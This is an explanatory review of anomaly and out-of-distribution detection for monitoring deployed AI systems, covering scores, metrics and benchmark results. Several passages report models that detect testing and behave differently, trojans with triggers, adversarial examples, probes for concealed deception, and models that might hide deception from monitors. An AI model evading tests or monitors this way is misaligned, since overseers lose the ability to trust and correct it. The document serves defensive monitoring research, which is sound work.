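# What anomaly detection can and cannot catch when monitoring AI systems

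## What anomaly detection is and why AI systems are monitored with it

Anomaly detection picks out cases that look different from a set of examples treated as normal. Banks use it to check card payments, and manufacturers use it to check parts on an assembly line. Organisations that run AI systems use it to monitor their own models because they expect problems to appear as something unusual in a model's inputs, internal activity or outputs.

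A hospital might use a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, to look for bleeding in brain scans. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic has released 17 imaging algorithms into its radiology practice since 2019 and has recently put more effort into monitoring them. A hospital using such a model wants a warning when a scan is of a kind the model cannot handle, before a doctor acts on the answer. The usual check comes too late because hospitals compare the model's past outputs with labels that radiologists produce by hand, as *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes.

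Suppose a shop lets a language model answer customers and issue refunds. The shop wants to know when a customer has found a new way to talk the model into paying out, when the model's replies cite a policy the shop does not have, and when there is an unusual run of refunds.

Testing before release does not remove the need for such warnings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report based on three workshops and 87 papers, gives three reasons: tests mostly take place in controlled settings, the same model can respond differently to the same input, and some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may act differently in real use. The report sorts monitoring into six kinds. Anomaly detection is mainly relevant to two of them, checking whether the system still works as intended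 and whether it is secure against attack and misuse. The report also notes that, after release, the correct answers an operator needs to check a model are often late, costly or missing. This makes anomaly detection attractive, because it strictly needs only a record of normal operation.

Here, a hazard is a source of possible harm, which can be an input, a fault in the model or a behaviour of the model. A monitor is a component that watches a deployed model and can raise an alarm, block an output or trigger a fallback. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the data used to define what is normal, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not.

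### New categories and changed conditions

An input can be out-of-distribution because it belongs to a category that was not in the training data, which researchers call semantic shift, or because a familiar category appears under changed conditions, which is called covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a system that encounters a bicycle but has never learned about bicycles, and covariate shift with a system that has to work at night, when the things around it are familiar but its performance is likely to drop.

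*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses probability to distinguish two kinds of shift, with X for the input and Y for its label. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but leaves the set of labels unchanged. Semantic shift changes the distribution of labels, P(Y), and also changes P(X), because new kinds of thing bring new inputs.

The operator decides which shifts should raise an alarm. Most work on OOD detection has aimed to find new categories, on the view that a good model should still recognize familiar things in poor light. Yang and colleagues name medical imaging as an exception, since a cautious hospital may want answers only on inputs like those in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of detectors for networks of linked items such as accounts and payments,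 shows that the same input can get opposite labels. A graph of a known class from a new domain is normal for a detector meant to find new classes but anomalous for one meant to find new domains. A detector's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it was meant to find.

### From reference data to an alarm

For most detectors, the operator first collects reference data, and the choice of data determines what counts as "normal". *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which concerns language models that carry out tasks in many steps, fits its monitors only on healthy runs. *TrajAD* (2026) studies the same kind of system but argues that a detector needs examples of failures to draw a firm boundary around them.

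The detector then gives each new case an anomaly score, which is higher when the case looks less like the reference data. The formula varies by method; a simple score for a classifier is its lack of confidence in its top answer. The detector flags a case z when its score S(z) exceeds a threshold τ, or S(z) > τ in the notation of Cai and colleagues. Operators can set τ at the 95th percentile of the scores of normal cases, so that about one normal case in twenty is flagged. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to borrow the equivalent practice from factories, where any reading outside statistical limits counts as a breach.

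Once the system detects an anomaly, it has to respond. It can pass the case to a person or fall back on a more conservative policy. With a model that acts in steps, *TrajAD* halts the run before the next step, and the model can return to the step that went wrong instead of starting again. In practice, this last stage is often the least developed. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was unclear what the plan was after an anomaly was found.

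Asking a language model whether anything looks different, instead of using a score and a threshold, can produce many false alarms. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested this approach on programs that adjust a computing service to demand. The language model GLM-5.2 received hourly summaries of ten normal days and of each day since, and had to say after every day whether the service had changed. In 57% of 46 failing deployments of programs from the coding system Codex, it answered "changed" before any change had happened. The figure was 71% for programs from one other model and 100% for programs from two more. GLM-5.2 might do better with extended reasoning, which was switched off, but in this test ten normal days were not enough for it to learn how much normal days vary.

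Operators also have to choose what to score. They can score the inputs, the activations (the numbers a network computes in its intermediate layers), the outputs, or, for a model that acts, the sequence of its actions. The choice often depends on what they can access. *Agent System Operations* (2026) sorts methods for language models by whether they require only the text, the text and the probability the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word), or both of these and the model's internal parameters. A company that rents a model over the internet may get only the text.

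A monitor with more access to a model can give earlier warning of failure. The monitors in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* observe behaviour from outside. They keep a running total that grows with each surprising step, and raise an alarm when it passes a limit. The paper acknowledges that the strongest challenge to this approach comes from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. Other researchers have reported that probes detect concealed deception and can predict a failure well before it shows in the model's behaviour.

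### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 cases, of which 100 are anomalies, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal cases | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real anomalies, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision falls as anomalies become rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same.

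All three numbers depend on the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, with ties counting as half, so a detector no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For example, if three anomalies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four normal cases score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the anomaly scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, and the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

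A detector with a middling AUROC can miss most anomalies. In one test by Cai and colleagues, a detector with an AUROC of 0.61 accepted 91.6% of anomalies when its threshold was set to accept 95% of normal cases.

Papers often also report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, whose meaning depends on which class the paper counts as positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts anomalies as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of normal cases that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, follows the same convention. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts normal cases as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts as normal when it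 accepts 95% of normal cases.

The two values can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose a detector scores 90% of anomalies above every normal case and scores the other 10% just like normal cases. If it accepts 95% of normal cases, it also accepts 95% of the anomalies that score like them, which is 9.5% of all anomalies. To catch 95% of all anomalies, it must flag half of the ones that score like normal cases, and so it also flags half of all normal cases. Its FPR95 is therefore 9.5% by one convention and 50% by the other.

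Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers which cite one another switch between the conventions without saying so. The confusion persists in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, which names anomalies as the positive class but sets the threshold using the normal data. Figures are safe to compare only when they are spelled out in words, such as "false alarms on 50% of normal cases when the detector catches 95% of anomalies".

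### What researchers hoped for in 2021

Some hazards come from attackers. An attacker can tamper with a model or its training data to plant a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. For example, a face-recognition lock with a trojan might work properly except that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can also leave the trained model unchanged and alter an input, often very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Such an input is called an adversarial example.

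*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) includes anomaly detection as a defence in a research roadmap with four parts: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. It places anomaly detection under monitoring, along with work on making a model's stated confidence trustworthy and on finding hidden functions such as trojans. It places adversarial examples under robustness.

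Monitoring was modelled on organisations that run nuclear power plants or aircraft carriers and seldom have disasters. Anomaly detectors would warn operators of potential hazards. They would have to catch most hazards with few false alarms, since staff who hear too many alarms start to ignore them. Detectors were also meant to catch misuse. People with bad intentions have reason to try new methods, because familiar ones are easier to recognise and block. A detector that reacts to unfamiliar methods could trigger a fail-safe and call in a person.

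The paper went further in its section on alignment, suggesting that anomaly detectors "could help spot when ML models are being deceptive or stating falsehoods" and could help decide when to stop a model that acts on its own. But it also warned that models able to plan might become skilled at hiding deception from monitors, and a model that succeeded would look normal. It reported that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise of a kind they had not seen before.

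The authors also asked for ways to tell a harmless oddity from a dangerous one, which are still needed. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a paper on monitoring chest X-ray classifiers, points out that an alarm may mean that the data have changed measurably, that the change affects information the classifier uses, or that the classifier now performs worse.

### Absent signals and ignored signals

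A detector can miss a hazard because the hazard leaves no trace in the monitored data, or because it leaves a trace that doesn't affect the detector's score.

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists changes in diagnostic criteria among the reasons a model's performance declines over time. New criteria can change the right answer for an X-ray without changing the X-ray, so an anomaly detector that looks only at images cannot detect the change.

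Training can also remove the signal a detector needs. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) studies detectors built on networks that learn without labels. Such a network learns a substitute task, and training tends to keep the information the task requires and discard the rest. Suppose an input consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the substitute task depends only on x₁. The paper proves that the most compact representation z sufficient for the task then contains no information about x₂, written I(x₂; z) = 0. If normal and anomalous inputs differ only in x₂, no score computed from z can distinguish them.

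The paper illustrates this with a detector for unfamiliar facial expressions whose network showed no strong response around the eyebrows and mouth. Real networks seldom lack the relevant information entirely, but the paper also shows that having almost none leads to a high error rate. Common benchmarks can hide the problem because they take their anomalies from a different collection of images, which differ from the normal ones in many other ways.

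Experiments by Cai and colleagues show that a detector can fail either because its data contain no signal or because it misses a signal that is there. They generated artificial networks and rewired the links of some nodes without changing the nodes' own features. A score that used only those features had no signal to detect and stayed near chance. Another score measured how well each node's features agreed with those of its neighbours. The rewiring had changed the neighbours, so this score's data did contain a signal, but it also stayed near chance.

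In another test, the researchers added nodes from new classes. Eight established detectors had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.64, while the simple score on raw features reached about 0.80. The features contained a usable signal that the established detectors mostly missed, but the comparison does not show whether their networks discarded it or their scoring methods failed to use it.

The fix for a missed anomaly depends on whether the data contain a signal of it. If they do, a better anomaly score can detect it. If they don't, the operator has to check something else, such as the model's activations instead of its outputs. For AI that reports chest X-rays as normal, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists reread a random sample of those X-rays.

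## How detectors score an input and what the scores measure

A detector computes a score from an input and a record of normal data, because it cannot observe where the input came from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) adopts the statistician Hawkins's definition of an outlier as an observation so different from the rest as to "arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". An exact test would compare p(x), how likely the normal source is to produce the input x, with q(x), how likely the other source is to produce it. The higher the ratio q(x)/p(x), the more likely x came from the other source. Operators can seldom calculate this ratio, because they have many examples from the normal source and usually none from the other.

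Detectors therefore score inputs on properties that are easier to measure. Confidence scores use a classifier's outputs, feature distances use the activations in one of its layers, and likelihood scores use a separate model of what normal inputs look like. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these measures whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, and that this mismatch causes errors that small fixes cannot remove. Their evidence comes mostly from image classifiers, which most research on the subject also studies.

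### Confidence in the known classes

A classifier with K classes computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability. The detector takes the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class and treats a low value as a sign of an anomaly, so the anomaly score is S(x) = −max p(y | x). For example, if the logits are 4, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. The top class then has a probability of 54.6/58.3, or 0.94, and the anomaly score is −0.94.

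A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. A network trained on handwritten digits classified random noise with an average confidence of 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits got even higher confidence and detection depends only on the order of the scores. The scores separated anomalies from normal data best when the two were very different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the AUROC was 0.95 against photographs of scenes. For a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, it was 0.80 against tweets but only 0.61 against weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

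Softmax also discards information. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an input with logits of 9, 6 and 5 gets the same 0.94 as one with 4, 1 and 0. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

The energy E(x) is −4.1 for the logits 4, 1 and 0, and −9.1 for 9, 6 and 5. A higher energy marks an input as more anomalous. The energy and the highest softmax probability are related by log max p(y | x) = E(x) + max fᵢ(x), where the fᵢ(x) are the logits. Normal inputs tend to have low energy and a high top logit, so adding energy and the top logit cancels part of the difference between normal and anomalous inputs.

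In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from the SVHN collection had almost the same softmax confidence (1.00 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11). Across six collections of anomalies, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the detector accepted an average of 33% of anomalies using the energy score and 51% using softmax confidence. The average AUROC was only slightly higher with the energy score (0.919, compared with 0.909), and it was lower on two of the six collections.

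Liu and colleagues also argue that energy reflects how common an input is in the normal data. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) writes this as p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the same for every input. Ordinary classifier training does not guarantee this relationship, because the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. A network could add a different constant to the logits of each image, which would change the image's energy without changing the loss. The energy score works to the extent that networks happen to learn larger logits for familiar inputs.

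Liu and colleagues can also fine-tune the network to assign higher energy to a chosen collection of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the normal data from those outliers. The score then measures how closely an input resembles the chosen outliers, and later anomalies may not resemble them.

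Without such training, confidence scores measure how clearly an input fits one of the known classes. Li and colleagues call doubt about which class fits "label uncertainty" and distinguish it from uncertainty about whether the input is in-distribution. Either can be high when the other is low.

A normal input can be hard to label. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, show objects from several of its 1,000 classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug on it. A classifier can reasonably divide its probability among those classes. Li and colleagues compared images that human annotators had given several valid labels with images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection drawn from classes outside those 1,000. Confidence scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

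A classifier can also confidently give an anomaly the wrong label. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. The confidence scores of larger ImageNet classifiers were no better than chance at separating photographs of striped patterns from normal images. Li and colleagues then tested 14 ImageNet models on three collections of anomalies. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images, maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5% of the anomalies on average. Energy, the largest logit and entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) each accepted over 60%.

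Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. BART, a language model, had been trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right on 96.3% of normal test cases. They gave it sentence pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, and from QNLI, which pairs questions with text from Wikipedia. At the same kind of threshold, four confidence scores accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of the SNLI pairs and between 82.6% and 88.4% of the QNLI pairs. A detector that ignored its input would accept 95%, so the scores were useless on SNLI at this threshold. However, SNLI is the same task in a new genre, and many operators would want the model to keep answering. The QNLI result is more worrying because QNLI is a different task, and the model's three answers do not fit it.

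### Distance in feature space

A detector can instead use the activations in the layer just before the logits, which researchers call the input's features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turn them into a score as follows:

1. Run the training data through the classifier and average the feature vectors φ(x) of each class c. This gives a class mean μ_c.
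2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. It records how widely each feature varies around its class mean and which features vary together.
3. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

In symbols, the score is

S(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes the distance depend on how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that lies 2 units from the class mean along the first feature gets a squared distance of 2²/2² = 1, which is unremarkable. An input 2 units away along the second gets 2²/0.5² = 16.

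The method assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such clouds lead to softmax probabilities of the same form as a classifier's. But other shapes can produce the same probabilities, so the assumption may fail for a given network. Mahalanobis++, a 2025 version by Müller and Hein, first rescales every feature vector to length 1. According to *MahaVar* (2026), this helps the features fit the Gaussian assumption better. *MahaVar* builds on Mahalanobis++ by also using how much an input's distances to the class means vary.

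Lee and colleagues tested their score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using SVHN house numbers as anomalies. At a 5% false alarm rate, maximum softmax probability detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain distance detected 55%. Shifting each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it, and combining the distances from all layers, raised the detection rate to 96% and the AUROC to 0.99.

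Such gains can depend on fitting the detector to examples of the anomalies beforehand. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) notes that Lee and colleagues fitted the weight of each layer on both normal and anomalous images, separately for each collection of anomalies. Lee and colleagues report that their method performs as well when they tune it on normal data alone. Later work also fits combinations of scores. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* tests these combinations on a collection left out of the fitting, and attributes an inflated gain to detectors learning to recognise particular datasets. Its own score, VarRatio, has no constants to tune and improved on Mahalanobis++ for 16 of 17 networks.

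Even a well-fitted distance measures only whether an input produces unusual features, and a classifier learns the features that help it tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on planes, cats and trucks until it was right 95% of the time, then showed it dogs. Training had required the network to distinguish cats only from planes and trucks, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

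To find out how much of the error comes from missing information, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate normal images from anomalies using the features of both. A real detector could not be trained this way on anomalies that have yet to occur. They tested the oracle on images it had not seen and treat any remaining error as irreducible, so that no score computed from the same features could avoid it. However, the oracle shows the limits of linear rules only, and a more flexible classifier might separate some cases that it cannot. The oracle could not cleanly separate normal images from ImageNet-OOD using features from any of the four ImageNet models tested.

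Much of the error, however, occurred even though the features contained the information needed to detect the anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in feature space, including many that do not help detect the anomalies in question. When Li and colleagues kept only a set of directions chosen with knowledge of the anomalies, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, this nearly closed the gap to the oracle. But the best directions for one collection were not the best for another, and the 32 that helped most against ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse at finding textures and iNaturalist's wildlife photographs.

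*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap with a different kind of score, which measures how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings and seven datasets, a classifier trained on labelled anomalies could identify them from these measurements with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted only on normal data came close to matching it. Balachandran presents this result as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument.

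The same work shows how a faulty test can make a detector look worse than it is. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below chance. The test counted memos as anomalies, although the model had trained on memos and the detector's reference data contained them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. This mistake cannot explain the result with dogs, which were absent from that network's training data. It also seems rare in standard benchmarks. Balachandran's check for it flagged only one of 24 pairs of normal and anomalous datasets, and that pair was just hard to separate.

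### Likelihood under a generative model

Classifier features may omit what makes an anomaly different. A generative model avoids this problem because it learns to represent whole inputs. It is trained on normal data to estimate the probability density p(x), which is high where normal inputs are concentrated and low where they are sparse. The anomaly score is −log p(x), usually divided by the number of values in the input to give bits per dimension.

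Likelihood scores can rank anomalies in the wrong order. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while SVHN house numbers averaged 2.389. Lower values mean higher likelihood, so the house numbers scored as more normal than new images of the kind the model was trained on. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the average difference was about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model showed the same reversal, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models did not remove it.

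In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues measured how this effect influenced anomaly detection. PixelCNN++, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.158 on house numbers. When a random house number was paired with a random CIFAR-10 image, the house number received the higher anomaly score less than one time in six. On random noise, the same model had a perfect AUROC of 1. Reversing the score would have raised the AUROC on house numbers to 0.842 but lowered it on noise to 0, so an operator would have had to know in advance which kind of anomaly to expect.

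Nalisnick and colleagues explain the reversal by the spread of the data. Take a one-dimensional model with density N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, its log density at x is −x²/2. Averaged over any data with mean 0 and variance σ², this is −σ²/2, which is higher the narrower the data are. A new set of inputs packed closely around the centre will therefore look more normal than the training data. For images, the corresponding approximation is

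average log p over new data − average log p over normal data ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_new − Σ_normal)]

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the two Σ matrices are the covariances of the pixel values. At a peak of the density, H is negative, so new data with the same mean and a smaller variance get a higher likelihood. SVHN's pixel values have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10's and a smaller variance. As the explanation predicts, making images greyer raised their likelihood. Images of a single flat colour had the lowest bits per dimension, 0.589, and therefore the highest likelihood, so a detector built on this model could rate a broken camera's blank frames as highly normal.

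Newer generative models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer, a model that learns to remove noise from images, trained on ImageNet. It was reasonably good at detecting iNaturalist photographs as anomalous but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them, so a score based on reconstruction did not separate them from normal images.

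Density also depends on how the data are represented. Suppose normal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they all have the same density. If an engineer records the square y of each value instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y), and small values look far more normal than large ones although the source has not changed. The ratio q(x)/p(x) stays the same because changing the representation multiplies both densities by the same factor.

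A model that learns too much detail can also give misleading scores. Li and colleagues imagine normal data made up of 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will give each dog breed about a hundredth of the probability it gives each cat breed. Dogs will then score as more anomalous than cats, even though the operator counts both as normal and wants to detect other animals.

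### What perfect knowledge of normal data leaves out

Suppose that normal readings follow N(0,1) and anomalies follow N(2,1), the same curve moved two units to the right. The operator knows the density of normal readings exactly and accepts a false alarm rate of 5%. Because that density is symmetric around 0, a likelihood detector flags readings above 1.96 or below −1.96, which catches about 52% of the anomalies.

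An operator who also knew that the anomalies lie on the right could flag only readings above 1.645, which would catch about 64% of anomalies at the same 5% false alarm rate. No rule can catch more at that rate, because q(x)/p(x) = exp(2x − 2) increases with x. Knowing the direction raises the AUROC from about 0.86 to 0.92. More normal data would not help the first operator, whose model of normal readings is already perfect.

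Li and colleagues use the same two curves to show that a worse model of the normal data can be a better detector. If the operator models normal readings as N(μ,1), the fit is best at μ = 0, but the AUROC is highest in the limit as μ moves infinitely far to the left. There the model describes the data very badly but ranks readings in the right order. They found a similar conflict when they modeled real ImageNet features with Gaussians, as the Mahalanobis method does, and gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. The fit to normal images steadily worsened while detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

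The example also shows why detectors still use normal data alone. If the anomalies lie around −2, the one-sided rule catches about 0.01% of them, while the likelihood rule still catches 52%. An operator who doesn't know what the next anomaly will look like may reasonably prefer the likelihood rule, which gives weaker but more even protection. The criticism by Li and colleagues shows how much detection is lost by not knowing this, but it doesn't give operators a way to find out.

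### Ensembles, combined scores and larger models

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task, and a detector can treat disagreement among them as a sign that an input may be anomalous. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. With more normal data, the models should agree more, even though anomalies remain just as possible. They illustrated this with a classifier for planes, dogs and trucks that kept a range of plausible settings for its last layer instead of a single one. With more training data, the range narrowed and detection fell to nearly the level of a single model.

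The test kept the features fixed, which favours the objection. Large networks can agree on all normal inputs and still respond differently to unfamiliar ones, so an ensemble whose members learn different features may still disagree in useful ways. It would still miss an anomaly that all its members confidently assign to the same class.

Combining confidence with feature distance helps only if the two scores fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to the maximum softmax probability, and also tested ViM, an established method that combines features and logits. Both improved texture detection for many models, but neither had a consistent advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. One would expect this where anomalies share the features of normal images, because the logits are computed from those same features.

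Detection improved with model size, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, from a small ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was trained on an internet-scale collection of images. Even for this largest model, the oracle's AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, which they count as over 5% irreducible error. For every model, the best of six practical scores did worse than the oracle. Much of the gap between them came from irrelevant directions in feature space, so for large models the main difficulty is often knowing which of the available information to use.

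### Distant anomalies and broad pretraining

The scores are much better at detecting anomalies that differ greatly from the normal data. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) shows why for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. Images from categories close to the normal ones overlap with them in feature space, while many of the more distant ones form separate groups. The paper's method follows an input's features through all the layers instead of using only the last. The paper added this information to relative Mahalanobis, a variant of Mahalanobis distance that subtracts an input's distance to the training data as a whole. This reduced the share of anomalies accepted as normal in 150 of 160 comparisons.

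There is also evidence that the scores detect more than the difficulty of an input. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 scores on 56 models and found that the scores could separate real anomalies even from the normal images that were hardest for each model, although errors on familiar inputs made detection worse. This is compatible with the AUROC of about 0.6 that Li and colleagues measured on images with several labels, because a real signal can still be too weak for an alarm.

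Li and colleagues concede that broad pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large and varied dataset, generally helps. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, detectors using maximum softmax probability accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD anomalies as normal with ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model. Using the largest logit instead lowered the DINOv2 figure to 45%.

Part of this benefit may come from having seen similar anomalies before. In a comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues noticed a sudden improvement among those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Such familiarity can help an operator when the anomalies are things that appear in public photographs, but it is less likely to help with a new kind of medical scan or a fault in a private factory.

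How well the newest models do on close anomalies depends heavily on the test. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for anomalies within ImageNet, which avoids the telltale differences between separate image collections. They started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier check could not assign to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Annotators examined each image using reverse image search and a description by GPT-5.4. They kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

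Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested 21 scores on eight image classifiers, again accepting 95% of normal images. The best combination, a rescaled form of relative Mahalanobis on DINOv3-7B, accepted 64.4% of the anomalies. With the older ResNet-50, the best score accepted 80.2%. With EVA02-L, another strong classifier, the lowest share of anomalies that any score accepted was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier benchmark whose images people had checked by hand. The 655 anomalies are especially hard cases because each had once passed a human check under the wrong label, and a deployed monitor would also meet easier ones. Even so, the results show that larger models have not solved the detection of close anomalies.

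### Describing anomalies in words

One way to give a detector some knowledge of anomalies is to add an "anything else" class to the classifier and train it on examples. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The new class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classifier's original classes.

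Vision-language models let the operator describe the alternatives in words instead of collecting images. Models such as CLIP learn to place pictures and text in a common space, where an image has a vector h(x) and a label such as "dog" has a vector t, both of length 1. Rozumnyi and colleagues write the similarity between them as

a(x, t) = exp(h(x)·t / τ)

With the usual value τ = 0.01, a rise of 0.01 in h(x)·t multiplies the similarity by about 2.7. MCM divides the similarity to each known class name by the sum over all of them and takes the largest result. This is the maximum softmax probability with written names in place of trained classes, so it also measures how clearly one known class stands out.

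A method called NegLabel adds a list of negative labels, which are names of things outside the known classes. It takes them from WordNet, a database of English words, and keeps those least similar to the known names. If t_c are the known names and n_m the negative ones, the score is

s(x) = Σ_c a(x, t_c) / [Σ_c a(x, t_c) + Σ_m a(x, n_m)]

A low s(x) marks an anomaly. Rearranging the score gives 1/s(x) − 1 = Σ_m a(x, n_m) / Σ_c a(x, t_c), which has the same form as the ratio q(x)/p(x), with the negative labels standing in for the unknown source. NegLabel therefore comes closer than the other scores to measuring whether an input came from a different source, but only for the kinds of sources its vocabulary covers. Another method, EOE, uses a language model to generate plausible outliers for the given set of classes.

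Vision-language models have not yet solved the hard cases. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight of them on their 655 images, both with and without negative labels. For one of the models, the best of seven scores that used no negative labels accepted 87.0% of the anomalies. Across all their tests, including those on ordinary classifiers, every combination of model and score accepted at least 51%.

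The choice of score also depends on the underlying model. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors built on three vision-language models, CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, and found that their ranking on one model did not carry over to the others. An operator who replaces the model therefore has to compare the scores again, even if the task and the normal data stay the same.

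## Unusual inputs, wrong answers and harmful behaviour

Operators usually monitor for unusual inputs as a proxy for wrong answers and harmful behaviour, which they want to prevent. But the three only partly overlap. A language model can correctly and harmlessly answer a question in a language missing from its monitor's reference data. It can get a routine sum wrong without hurting anyone. It can also help someone commit fraud by accurately answering a common kind of request.

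An anomaly score can reveal errors and harm only when they coincide with something unusual. Researchers have measured how often that happens, first for errors by image classifiers and more recently for misbehaviour by language models.

### The inputs a model gets right

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that it gets right:

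D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

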